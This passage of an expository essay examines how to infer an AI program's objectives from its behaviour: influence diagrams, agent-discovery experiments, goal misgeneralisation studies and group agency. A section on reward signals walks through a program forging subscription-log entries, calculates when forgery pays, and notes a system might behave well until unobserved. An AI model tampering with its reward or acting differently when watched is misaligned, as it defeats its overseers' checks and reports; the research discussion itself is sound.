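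A carelessly specified model could give a different answer. Suppose the model includes three options for the stone, which are to roll left, roll right or stay put. Rolling in one of those directions would bring it to the cheese, but it always stays put. Staying put never yields cheese, so the best prediction comes from treating the stone as an agent that avoids cheese, and the score is $\log3-\log2\approx0.41$. The error is in the list of options, because MEG requires the analyst to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and nobody can run a policy in which the stone rolls by itself.

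The black hole example is meant to be harder. A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' result about agents without influence applies when the causal graph has no directed path from the decision to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a modeller could draw such a path here, since the mouse's choices lead to different places on the way, and infer that the verdict depends on the modeller's ontology.

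For a utility over ending up in the black hole, the score is 0 with or without the arrow, because all policies have the same expected utility. This holds even where the result about graphs doesn't apply. Changing the target does change the score. If the observer asks about the route instead of the destination, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. It seems right that the scores differ, since they measure different things about the mouse.

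### Which cheese, and whose

The objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse might want any cheese or only this piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later, or its real goal might be to stave off hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the list of such alternatives is endless.

The last question is about a later effect of eating. If what the mouse eats screens off its movements from its hunger, the theorem applies, and a goal about eating fits at least as well as a goal about hunger. The other questions are about how finely to describe the goal. MEG can distinguish "wants cheese" from "wants cheddar" when the mouse has access to both cheddar and another cheese, as in the first two rows of the cheese table. If cheddar is the only cheese in the grid, the two goals have identical scores. Adding an option can settle any one such distinction, as with the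 monthly and annual plans, but no finite series of experiments would settle them all.

MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables and can be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something nobody measured. Replacing a detailed variable with a yes-or-no one can also change the score. In CliffWorld, a goal that was too narrow still scored highest, even though every goal had an exact definition. That result supports Rajcic and Søgaard's worry better than their own examples do.

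Their final case has two mice and one piece of cheese. The mice move simultaneously, and each observes the other's decision. The causal graph therefore contains a cycle, and MEG is not defined for graphs with cycles. Taken literally, the set-up is impossible, because two simultaneous choices cannot each be a response to the other. If each mouse responds to the other's previous step, a graph with separate nodes for each time step has no cycle. An observer can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment and compute the score as usual.

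The answer holds only for that policy of the second mouse. Suppose both mice run to the cheese, and each gets it half the time. The first mouse's chance of cheese is half what it would be alone, but the scale of utility doesn't affect the score, which is still 0.69. If the second mouse becomes slightly faster and always arrives first, the first mouse's score drops to 0, although it runs as before.

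The difficulty is greater if the mice adapt to each other's policies, for instance if one moves away from the cheese as a bluff. Judging a bluff requires modelling how the other mouse would interpret it and how the first mouse expects the other to interpret it. Methods from game theory can solve small cases by finding an equilibrium, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues expect that MEG may be intractable in large environments even with a single agent. Despite their criticisms, Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the modelling assumptions openly and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

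## Experiments that tell an objective from its proxies

A recommender that always shows article A has the same MEG score for clicks as for subscriptions, and observing it for another year would not show which one it pursues. Article A is the best choice for both objectives because readers who click are more likely to subscribe. An experimenter can change that link so that one article is best for clicks and another is best for subscriptions, then see which one the program shows.

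Suppose the site covers every opened article with a pop-up so annoying that only 1% of the readers who click go on to subscribe. Readers who don't click never see the pop-up, and 2% of them subscribe, as before. The click rates are still 60% for A and 30% for B. With a subscription worth 100, a click now has an induced utility of 1 and the absence of a click has an induced utility of 2, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
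EU(A)&=0.6\times1+0.4\times2=1.4\\
EU(B)&=0.3\times1+0.7\times2=1.7
\end{aligned}
$$

A program that seeks subscriptions has reason to move to B, and one that seeks clicks has reason to stay with A.

Some programs might value both subscriptions and clicks. Suppose a program values a subscription at 100 and each click at an extra $w$ for its own sake. After the pop-up, A scores $1.4+0.6w$ and B scores $1.7+0.3w$, so the program stays with A if $w$ is greater than 1. An observer might then call it a click-seeker, even if it values a click at only a fiftieth of a subscription. A stronger reversal is more informative. If 2% of clickers and 10% of non-clickers subscribed, A would score $5.2+0.6w$ and B $7.6+0.3w$, and the program would stay with A only if $w$ were greater than 8. An observer can therefore estimate $w$ from the subscription rates at which the program switches.

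### A program that hasn't noticed the change

A program that keeps showing A after the pop-up may be pursuing clicks, or it may be pursuing subscriptions and still predicting that clicks lead to them. Its behaviour is the same in both cases.

The mistaken belief could last a long time. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling a subscription rate of 1.7% from one of 1.4% takes about 27,000 readers per article. Before the change, telling 6.8% from 4.4% would have taken about 1,400. A program that always shows A gets no data on B. It could still infer that B is better if it tracks clicks, because among A's readers, those who click are now half as likely to subscribe as those who don't. Whether it does so depends on its design as well as its goal.

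Staying with A is therefore weak evidence that the program seeks clicks. Switching to B is stronger evidence that it doesn't, because a program that sought only clicks would lose half of them by switching. But switching doesn't show that the program seeks subscriptions, since one that seeks renewals would also switch.

Retraining the program on subscriptions after the change removes the ignorance, but the result then describes the training process, because the retrained program will show B regardless of what the old one valued. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence for their own definition of agents. Under that definition, most policies learned by reinforcement learning don't count as agents once training has ended, but a policy together with its training process does. They compare such a policy to a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat won't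 adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

To learn about the trained program, an experimenter has to convey the change in a form the program can use, such as a sentence in a language model's prompt. It also helps to check separately that the program has this information, for instance by having it predict how many readers of each article will subscribe. If it predicts more subscriptions from B and still shows A, missing information is no longer a good explanation for the choice.

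### Cutting a variable off from its effects

Kenton and colleagues turn the changed-link idea into a general procedure. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The experimenter changes mechanism variables, such as the click and subscription rates, in a way the system can learn about, and records whether its policy changes.

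A program may respond to the click rates because it pursues clicks or because it pursues subscriptions, which depend on clicks. To distinguish the two, the experimenter makes everything downstream of clicks independent of them, for example by arranging that 5% of readers subscribe whether or not they click, and then changes the click rates again. A program that still responds can't be doing so for the sake of subscriptions. The experimenter also checks that the program responds because of what its own choice brings about, by having the site show a random article whatever the program picks. A program that chooses articles for their consequences then has no reason to respond to any of the rates.

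| Experiment | Click-seeker | Subscription-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the click rates of A and B | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Lower the subscription rate of clickers to 1% | Stays with A | Switches to B |
| Give all readers a 5% subscription rate, then swap the click rates | Switches to B | Doesn't respond |
| Show a random article whatever the program picks, then change any rate | Doesn't respond | Doesn't respond |

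The cut can detect a weaker preference for clicks than the reversal can. When every reader is equally likely to subscribe, the articles differ only in the clicks they attract, so clicks decide the choice even if the agent values them only slightly. In the reversal, a click had to be worth more than 1 to decide the choice.

Kenton and colleagues draw an edge from a variable's mechanism to the agent's policy when the policy responds to that mechanism. The edge is terminal if the response persists when the experimenter cuts the variable off from its effects, but disappears when the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese on an icy floor adapts to how slippery the floor is. It stops adapting if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so its position is only instrumental. Its response to where the cheese is likely to be is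 terminal, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model.

One algorithm finds the arrows by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one of the two and checking whether the other changes. The recommender has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other variables. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist. The algorithm then makes the cuts and marks the terminal edges. A second algorithm uses these edges to identify decisions and utilities, since a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision.

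They prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent.
- Agents choose optimally under every intervention.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its causes.

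The proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally under every intervention, which implies that it knows about each change, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that fails to notice the pop-up. The rule about ties matters when all readers subscribe at a rate of 5%. An agent seeking subscriptions is then indifferent between the articles, and if it chose at random, it might switch by chance and appear to want clicks. The proof also assumes that the experimenter can install any mechanism, which is easy in a simulation but not on a real website, where nobody can make every reader click.

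### The utility that was left out

Suppose an analyst records articles and clicks but not subscriptions. An agent that seeks subscriptions responds to the click rates, and the analyst's model has no link from clicks to a later variable that could be cut, so the algorithms will label clicks as the utility. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, if the true utility variable is missing from the model, those of its causes that are present take its place.

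Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. A blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the makers produce, and the thermometer determines whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the correctness of the readings, the kind of thermometer becomes the utility, and if the blueprint is left out instead, the thermometer becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues consider all of these descriptions reasonable in context, and conclude that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on the modeller's choice of frame.

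Because of this relativity, the procedure can show that an objective is instrumental more firmly than it can show that one is terminal. If a program still responds to click rates after the experimenter has cut off subscriptions, then subscriptions aren't the reason, but advertising income might be, if clicks bring it in and the model leaves it out. If the program understood the change and stops responding, then it doesn't value clicks for themselves or for any other effect that the experiment left in place, and adding more variables to the model won't overturn that conclusion.

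### How many environments it takes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a series of such experiments can reveal about an agent's objective if the agent behaves optimally in each of them. Reward functions that differ only in scale and shift lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish them, and there is no need to. Others lead to different optimal behaviour in some environments, but not in those the observer has seen. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and the right choice of environments removes it.

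In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at square $y$, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that $y$ is rewarding too. In another arrangement, with $x$ at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$ instead, which limits how much more $x$ can be worth than $y$.

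An experimenter who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states needs few environments to measure how the agent values each state. In each environment, the states are paired, and the agent can either stay in its current state or move to the other member of the pair, so its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. As in a knockout tournament, half the candidates drop out each time, until only the best state remains. A second tournament finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent is indifferent. With 1,000 states, and a precision of 1% of the range from worst to best, this takes about 27 environments.

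Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls, in 10-by-10 mazes. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the others have none. Their best estimate from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. For a series of mazes, they suggest choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and they prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than an ideal plan.

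These results apply to rewards defined over the experimenter's list of states. If "subscribed" is a single state, no environment will reveal a preference for annual plans. The results also require the agent to know how each new environment works and respond optimally to it. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Predicting a new situation from old behaviour

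Amin and Singh take the agent's knowledge as given and try to infer its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) mostly do the reverse. Their observer can see the agent's utility but not its model of the world. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in its training environment, and ask which choices the observer can rule out in a new one.

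Their main example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which also affects recovery, takes one value in 40% of patients and another in 60%. Doctors want to use the program for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure that 40% had naturally. The program could have either of two models of how patients respond:

| Situation | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
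|---|---|---|
| Training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data exactly, including how often each blood pressure occurs together with recovery. The data show how the 40% respond to each treatment, but not how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were different, so the program could believe anything about that response. As far as the observer can tell, the program's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so it could choose either treatment even though its objective is known.

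The range is narrower if the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose 95% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and 80% of them recovered with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. The program must then see an advantage for treatment 1 of at least

$$0.95\times0.8-(0.95\times0.2+0.05)=0.52$$

whatever it believes about the other 5%, and the observer can predict its choice. Experiments in several environments narrow the range further. If the program learns only that some mechanism has changed, without learning how, Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour rules out nothing.

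They also consider a program whose goal is a hidden measure of success instead of the recorded one. Without an assumption connecting the two measures, an observer cannot infer anything from past behaviour about the program's choices in a new situation. Suppose the observer can assume that at least 90% of recorded recoveries count as successes by the hidden measure, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. The lower bound on the program's advantage for treatment 1 is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the goal and −1 with no information.

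These are worst-case bounds, because they allow any belief that fits the data. A real program probably generalises in more regular ways, and a good guess may often be right even without a guarantee. Still, a record from before the pop-up can't replace the changed-link test, and even an observer who runs that test has to separate unknown beliefs from an unknown goal.

### Coins, keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran early experiments of this kind on neural networks. They trained programs on simple video games, then tested them on altered versions without further training. In CoinRun, the program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and went to the end of the level,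 avoiding obstacles as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where a program stops doing anything sensible.

"Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both explain this behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through it.

Another experiment tested which of two coarser versions of the same goal a program was pursuing. The program trained in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, so it could have been seeking yellow things or lines. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

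In the experiment closest to clicks and subscriptions, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect keys and open chests. Each key could open one chest, and the program earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested the program in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Once the program has a key for each chest, the induced utility of another key is zero, and collecting it only delays the reward. The program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

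Langosco and colleagues describe the program as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but caution that other objectives might also explain its behaviour. The change was visible, since the keys and chests appeared on the screen. But keys had always been scarce in training, so a program that wanted chests might never have learned that spare keys are useless. The attempts to reach the pictures are harder to explain as a mistaken plan for opening chests. They suggest that the program responded to the sight of a key, which could reflect a goal of having keys or a simple reflex.

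Later experiments tested how much varied training is needed to remove such proxy objectives. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that a program trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

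Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game of keys and chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys was nearly always right. A small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. With standard training, the program behaved as if its goal were to collect keys until these levels made up about 10% of the total. In a maze where cheese usually lay on a dish, the program learned to follow the cheese instead of the dish when the two were separated in just 1% of levels.

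They also prove that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. If the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, a program that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may therefore produce a program that pursues the proxy, and this often happened in the experiments.

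Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. A key-collector does badly when keys are plentiful, so those levels come up more often. In mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed. In the harder keys-and-chests task, the most flexible version worked well when the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly. It did worse than standard training when it had to estimate that score from the program's own experience, because a program that rarely opens many chests in levels with plentiful keys provides a poor estimate of the best possible score there.

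Levels that distinguish a goal from a proxy can thus be used for testing or training, but using the same kind of level for both works less well. Once a program has trained on levels with spare keys, good behaviour on them shows that training corrected its reliance on that proxy, but the program may be pursuing another proxy that agrees with the goal on both kinds of level.

### A key without a door

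A language model can read about a change instead of discovering it. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Such moves were rare, since on average 97.2% of the moves in a run were optimal. Some of them would go towards the key by chance alone, because up to half of all possible steps on an open grid bring the model closer to any given square.

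In another test, the grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If neither the key nor anything else affected its choice of path, it would have done so in about half. But models can favour one direction over another, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path in an otherwise identical grid without the key. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

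If the model had a stable objective of collecting keys, it would accept detours up to a certain length and refuse longer ones. Its pickup rate should then fall as the key gets further from the path, and it should almost always pick up a key that requires no extra steps. The 67.3% pickup rate on the two-path grid doesn't seem to fit this pattern, though a weak preference for keys is still possible.

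The model may instead have a habit of fetching the key and then going to the goal, which it sometimes starts without checking whether there is a door. Arghal and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, where keys often mean progress in a game.

The model may also have misunderstood the task. The prompt for these grids explained keys and doors at some length and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. The model could have misread this as an instruction to collect the key. Finally, the key may just have distracted the model for a few moves without becoming part of any plan, which would explain why the model sometimes moved towards the key but never picked it up.

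The model ignored the key in 83% of runs without a door, so a habit, a misreading or a distraction seems more likely than a goal. Further experiments could separate these explanations. Removing the passage about keys from the prompt would test for a misreading. Replacing the letter K with an arbitrary symbol, explained in the same way, would remove the association with games. Varying the length of the detour would measure how far out of its way the model will go.

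The model's internal activity contains some information about where the goal is and about several moves ahead. Arghal and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from this activity, and the networks recovered the rough positions of the model and the goal. A similar network used activity from just after the model had reasoned about the grid to predict its next move, and was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

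It is less clear whether the model acts on the grid that these networks reconstruct. Overall, its moves fit the real grid at least as well as the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues also copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. Copying it at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying it at all layers always did. An observer can read the information at one layer, but the behaviour seems to depend on many. The reconstruction also had no category for keys, so it can't show whether the model sometimes treated the key's square as a goal.

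### The reward signal and what it measures

A program that learns from rewards may value the number it receives or the thing that the number is supposed to measure. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an imaginary box that displays how good the state of the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display, and the program receives the camera's reading as its reward. Everything the program has experienced fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number in front of the camera.

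The program can separate them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows a lower number. This is the changed-link test, which the program runs on the source of its own reward. In this example the paper raises the reward, so a program that cares only about reward has reason to keep the camera covered.

Such a test can be worthwhile even if the program considers success unlikely. Suppose the recommender earns 6.8 per reader by showing A, and would earn 100 per reader if a forged entry in the subscription log counted. By trying a forgery, it loses at most the 6.8 from one reader. If it assigns a 1% probability to the forgery working, the expected gain is about $0.01\times(100-6.8)=0.93$ for each later reader, which exceeds the loss after eight later readers. Penalties for forgery would change this calculation.

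Cohen and colleagues' program always has the same goal, reward, but is uncertain about what produces it. A program that values subscriptions themselves would have no reason to forge a log entry, even if it had learned that the log determined its reward. The two programs behave alike until someone gives them access to the log.

Their argument covers agents that plan to maximise future reward and don't start out strongly convinced that the box is what counts. Training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. The CoinRun program ran past the coin that would have earned it a reward, which seems to be evidence that it wasn't seeking reward. But a false belief is a possible explanation in this experiment too, because a reward-seeker that believed the reward lay at the end of the level would have done the same.

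An engineer could give the recommender access to the log and see whether it forges entries. If it forges entries knowing that no one subscribed, real subscriptions aren't all it values. If it forges none, it may not have realised that it could, or it may have recognised the test. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals might behave well when that is useful to it. A reward-seeker that expects engineers to close the log after a forgery has reason to wait until nobody is checking. If it waits, it will behave during the test as a program that wants subscriptions would.

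## Systems whose parts have objectives of their own

The recommender has so far had one objective, though at times nobody could tell which one. Many learning programs have parts with separate objectives. In an actor-critic program, a standard design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the recommender works this way and receives a reward of 100 for each subscription. The critic learns to predict 6.8 for article A and 4.4 for article B, so the actor shows A. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the article it shows, so an inflated prediction of 50 would raise that score without adding any subscribers. The critic's score depends only on the squared gap between its prediction and the actual reward, and a smaller gap is better. Even with the best possible predictions,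 the squared gap averages about 634 for A and 421 for B, because B wins subscriptions less often and its rewards therefore vary less. The critic would therefore score better if the actor showed B. Neither part has subscriptions as its objective, yet the program as a whole shows the article that wins more subscribers, and it would switch if the other article began to win more.

### A diagram that misses the incentive

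A modeller might draw an influence diagram of this program with the critic as the only agent, treating the actor as a device that carries out the critic's advice. In that diagram, the critic's predictions affect its error only through the prediction for the article shown. The click and the reward also affect the error, but they lie on a path that starts from the article, not from the critic's decision. The graphical test for incentives covers only paths from the decision to a utility node, so under this test the critic has no incentive to influence clicks or subscriptions.

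Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis because of this apparently reasonable diagram. They agree with him that the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, because in any practical sense the system is trying to influence both variables.

The diagram is wrong because the link from critic to actor runs between their mechanisms. If the click rates of A and B change, the critic learns new predictions, and the actor then adopts a new policy. If an experimenter changes the click rates but holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps the same policy. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents detects both facts and produces a diagram with two agents, to which the single-agent test doesn't apply. They also draw a coarser diagram that contains only the action, the state it leads to and the reward, with a single agent that maximises reward. The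 test finds the expected incentive in that diagram.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal from *Agent Incentives*. The proposal aims to remove a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. No path in the diagram runs from the posts through the changed opinions to the predicted clicks. But designers often fit such models to data on past clicks. If users responded to posts differently, the data would be different, and so would the model and the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues think the proposal was probably meant for a model obtained in another way, but the diagram fits both cases. They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

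### Matching the parts to the whole

Kenton and colleagues considered the coarse diagram of the actor-critic program accurate but didn't prove it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is. They describe both levels as causal games, which are influence diagrams that can contain several agents, and give every variable a mechanism. A variable counts as an agent with a given utility function if its policy is a best response to the other mechanisms, whatever they are.

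Two sets of maps connect the levels. Value maps, written $\tau$, translate the values of detailed variables into values of coarse ones. Intervention maps, written $\omega$, translate changes to detailed mechanisms into changes to coarse mechanisms. The coarse game is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if, for every change $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\mid do(y)\big)=P_{\text{coarse}}\big(V^*\mid do(\omega(y))\big)$$

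On the left, an analyst makes the change in the detailed game, lets all the agents adapt, and translates the result. On the right, the analyst translates the change first and lets the coarse agents adapt. If a game has several stable outcomes, both sides must give the same set of outcomes. The abstraction is strong if every possible change to the coarse mechanisms also has a detailed counterpart.

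This is causal abstraction with agents added, so the coarse model has to predict how they will adapt. For the recommender, the maps keep the article, the click and the reward as they are, and leave out the critic. Let $s_a$ be the click rate of article $a$, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the average rewards after a click and after no click. The critic's prediction is

$$Q(a)=s_a\,r_1+(1-s_a)\,r_0=E[R\mid a]$$

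The actor picks the article with the largest $Q(a)$, which is also the article a reward-maximiser would pick. If the site swaps the two click rates, the critic's predictions become 4.4 for A and 6.8 for B, so the actor switches to B, as does the single agent in the coarse model. Because the equation holds for all click rates and rewards, Jørgensen and colleagues can prove that the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction containing one agent that maximises reward.

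The proof assumes that the critic correctly predicts the value of both articles. A low error doesn't guarantee this, because the critic is penalised only for its prediction about the article shown. Suppose B acquires the persuasive headline that raises its true value to 8.6, while the critic still predicts 4.4. The actor keeps showing A, so the prediction for B is never tested. Neither part can improve its own score by changing alone, even though the program is failing to maximise reward. Engineers reduce this risk by having such programs occasionally try other actions.

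The coarse model also does not cover changes to the critic. If an engineer freezes the critic's predictions and then swaps the click rates, the program will keep showing A. "It maximises reward" is therefore exact for changes to readers' behaviour but not for changes to the program's own parts.

### Two agents with the same goal

Agents with identical objectives do not always form a single agent more readily than an actor and a critic do. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example, adapted here to the news site. One program chooses a plain or bold headline, and another chooses a plain or bold picture. The site earns 1 if both are plain, 2 if both are bold and 0 if they differ. Both programs maximise the site's earnings.

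A single agent would choose bold for both. With two programs, it is also stable for both to choose plain, since either program would reduce the earnings to 0 by switching alone. The coarse game isn't a mechanised abstraction of the detailed game because it has only one stable outcome, while the detailed game has two. It becomes one if each program picks the option that would be best once the other had adapted to it. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first mover rationality.

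Foresight of this kind would have the opposite effect on the actor-critic program. A critic that anticipated the actor's response could predict 0 for A and 4.4 for B. The actor would then show B, the false prediction about A would never add to the critic's error, and the critic's average error would fall from 634 to 421. So whether a group acts as one agent depends on both what its members pursue and how they reason about each other.

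### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out agency at the coarse level. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Suppose the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction. Then a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- None of the parts that make up the variable has a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms.
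- The coarse description preserves every distinction among the direct causes of the variable.

The need for the second condition is less obvious. Suppose a program follows a fixed table, showing A to new readers and B to returning ones, and half the readers are new. In a coarse description that records only "a reader arrived", the program's policy is to show A half the time. If an advertising campaign then raises the share of returning readers to 80%, the program shows A only 20% of the time. Its policy seems to have adapted to the change, but the table is the same.

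John Wentworth's essay *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020) asks instead how agents can arise from parts that aren't agents. He argues that adding arrows to an ordinary causal model never produces an agent, but that an ordinary model might have an abstraction that contains one. His example is an outlier detector for several measurements of the same hidden quantity. Such a detector could be an alarm that sounds when one of five thermometers in a room gives a reading far from the others, as when someone forces it to read 35 °C. At a coarser level, the alarm seems to inspect the causal model of the room and respond when an arrow from the room's temperature to a thermometer is missing.

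The alarm's rule never changes, so the alarm meets the first condition for ruling out agency. It seems to respond to a change of mechanism because the coarse description omits the readings that carry information about the change. Wentworth doesn't consider the alarm a full agent, since an agent's choices would also affect the things its model describes. He leaves open the general question of which models without agents have abstractions that contain agents.

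The distinction between inputs and mechanisms matters for language models, whose weights normally stay fixed after training. A model can still respond to a new situation described in its prompt, but the prompt is an input. For a team of such models, what the proposition implies depends on what an observer records, even if the team's behaviour is the same. If the observer records every message, the proposition implies that the team isn't a non-trivial agent. If the observer records only the tasks and the results, the second condition fails and the proposition rules out nothing.

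### Countries as agents

Exact matches will be rare in large groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured an approximate one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}\,q_c-b_{ci}\,q_c^2-d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q$ is the world total. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers some citizens' taste for pollution, $a_{ci}$. The coarse model replaces the citizens of each country with a single agent whose utility has the same form, with coefficients $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. Its best response is

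$$q_c=\tfrac12\alpha_c-\delta_c\,Q,\qquad \alpha_c=\frac{A_c}{B_c},\quad \delta_c=\frac{D_c}{B_c}$$

The researchers estimated $\delta_c$ first and assumed that interventions leave it unchanged. They then trained a neural network to map changes in the citizens' preferences to new values of $\alpha_c$, and tested its predictions on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its original level, or at its original average where voting involves chance.

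| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. This total has the same form as the utility the model assigns to the country, so each country is exactly an agent by construction. The remaining error comes from estimating the translation.

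Median voting is a more realistic test, and the low error there is encouraging but limited evidence that countries pursue objectives. For fixed values of $\delta_c$, the choice $\alpha_c=2(q_c+\delta_cQ)$ reproduces any pollution levels, whether or not the countries pursue anything. The network could also use changes to every citizen in the world when setting each country's $\alpha_c$. Its success shows that the outcome of the vote is a regular, learnable function of citizens' preferences. A stricter test would let $\alpha_c$ depend only on the country's own citizens, as the definition of an intervention map requires. The model would then have to use a country's $\delta_c$ alone to predict how that country reacts to a tax abroad.

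Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Once the draw is known, each country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility function. But the intervention doesn't reveal who will be drawn, so a model with one fixed objective per country can't predict the result and scores poorly. The poor score shows that a country's objective changes with each draw, not that the country lacks one at any given moment.

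### A decision that no member supports

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency and Supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a question generally has to depend on its members' judgments on many related questions, rather than on that question alone.

Imagine three editors who agree that they should publish a story only if it is accurate, lawful and in the public interest:

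| Editor | Accurate? | Lawful? | In the public interest? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the editors vote separately on all four questions, the group contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the three conditions and publishing when all three pass, but then it publishes a story that every editor thinks it should reject. If all three editors instead reject the story because they consider it inaccurate, their views on whether to publish are the same as before, but the group doesn't publish. An observer who knew only whether each editor wanted to publish therefore couldn't predict the group's decision.

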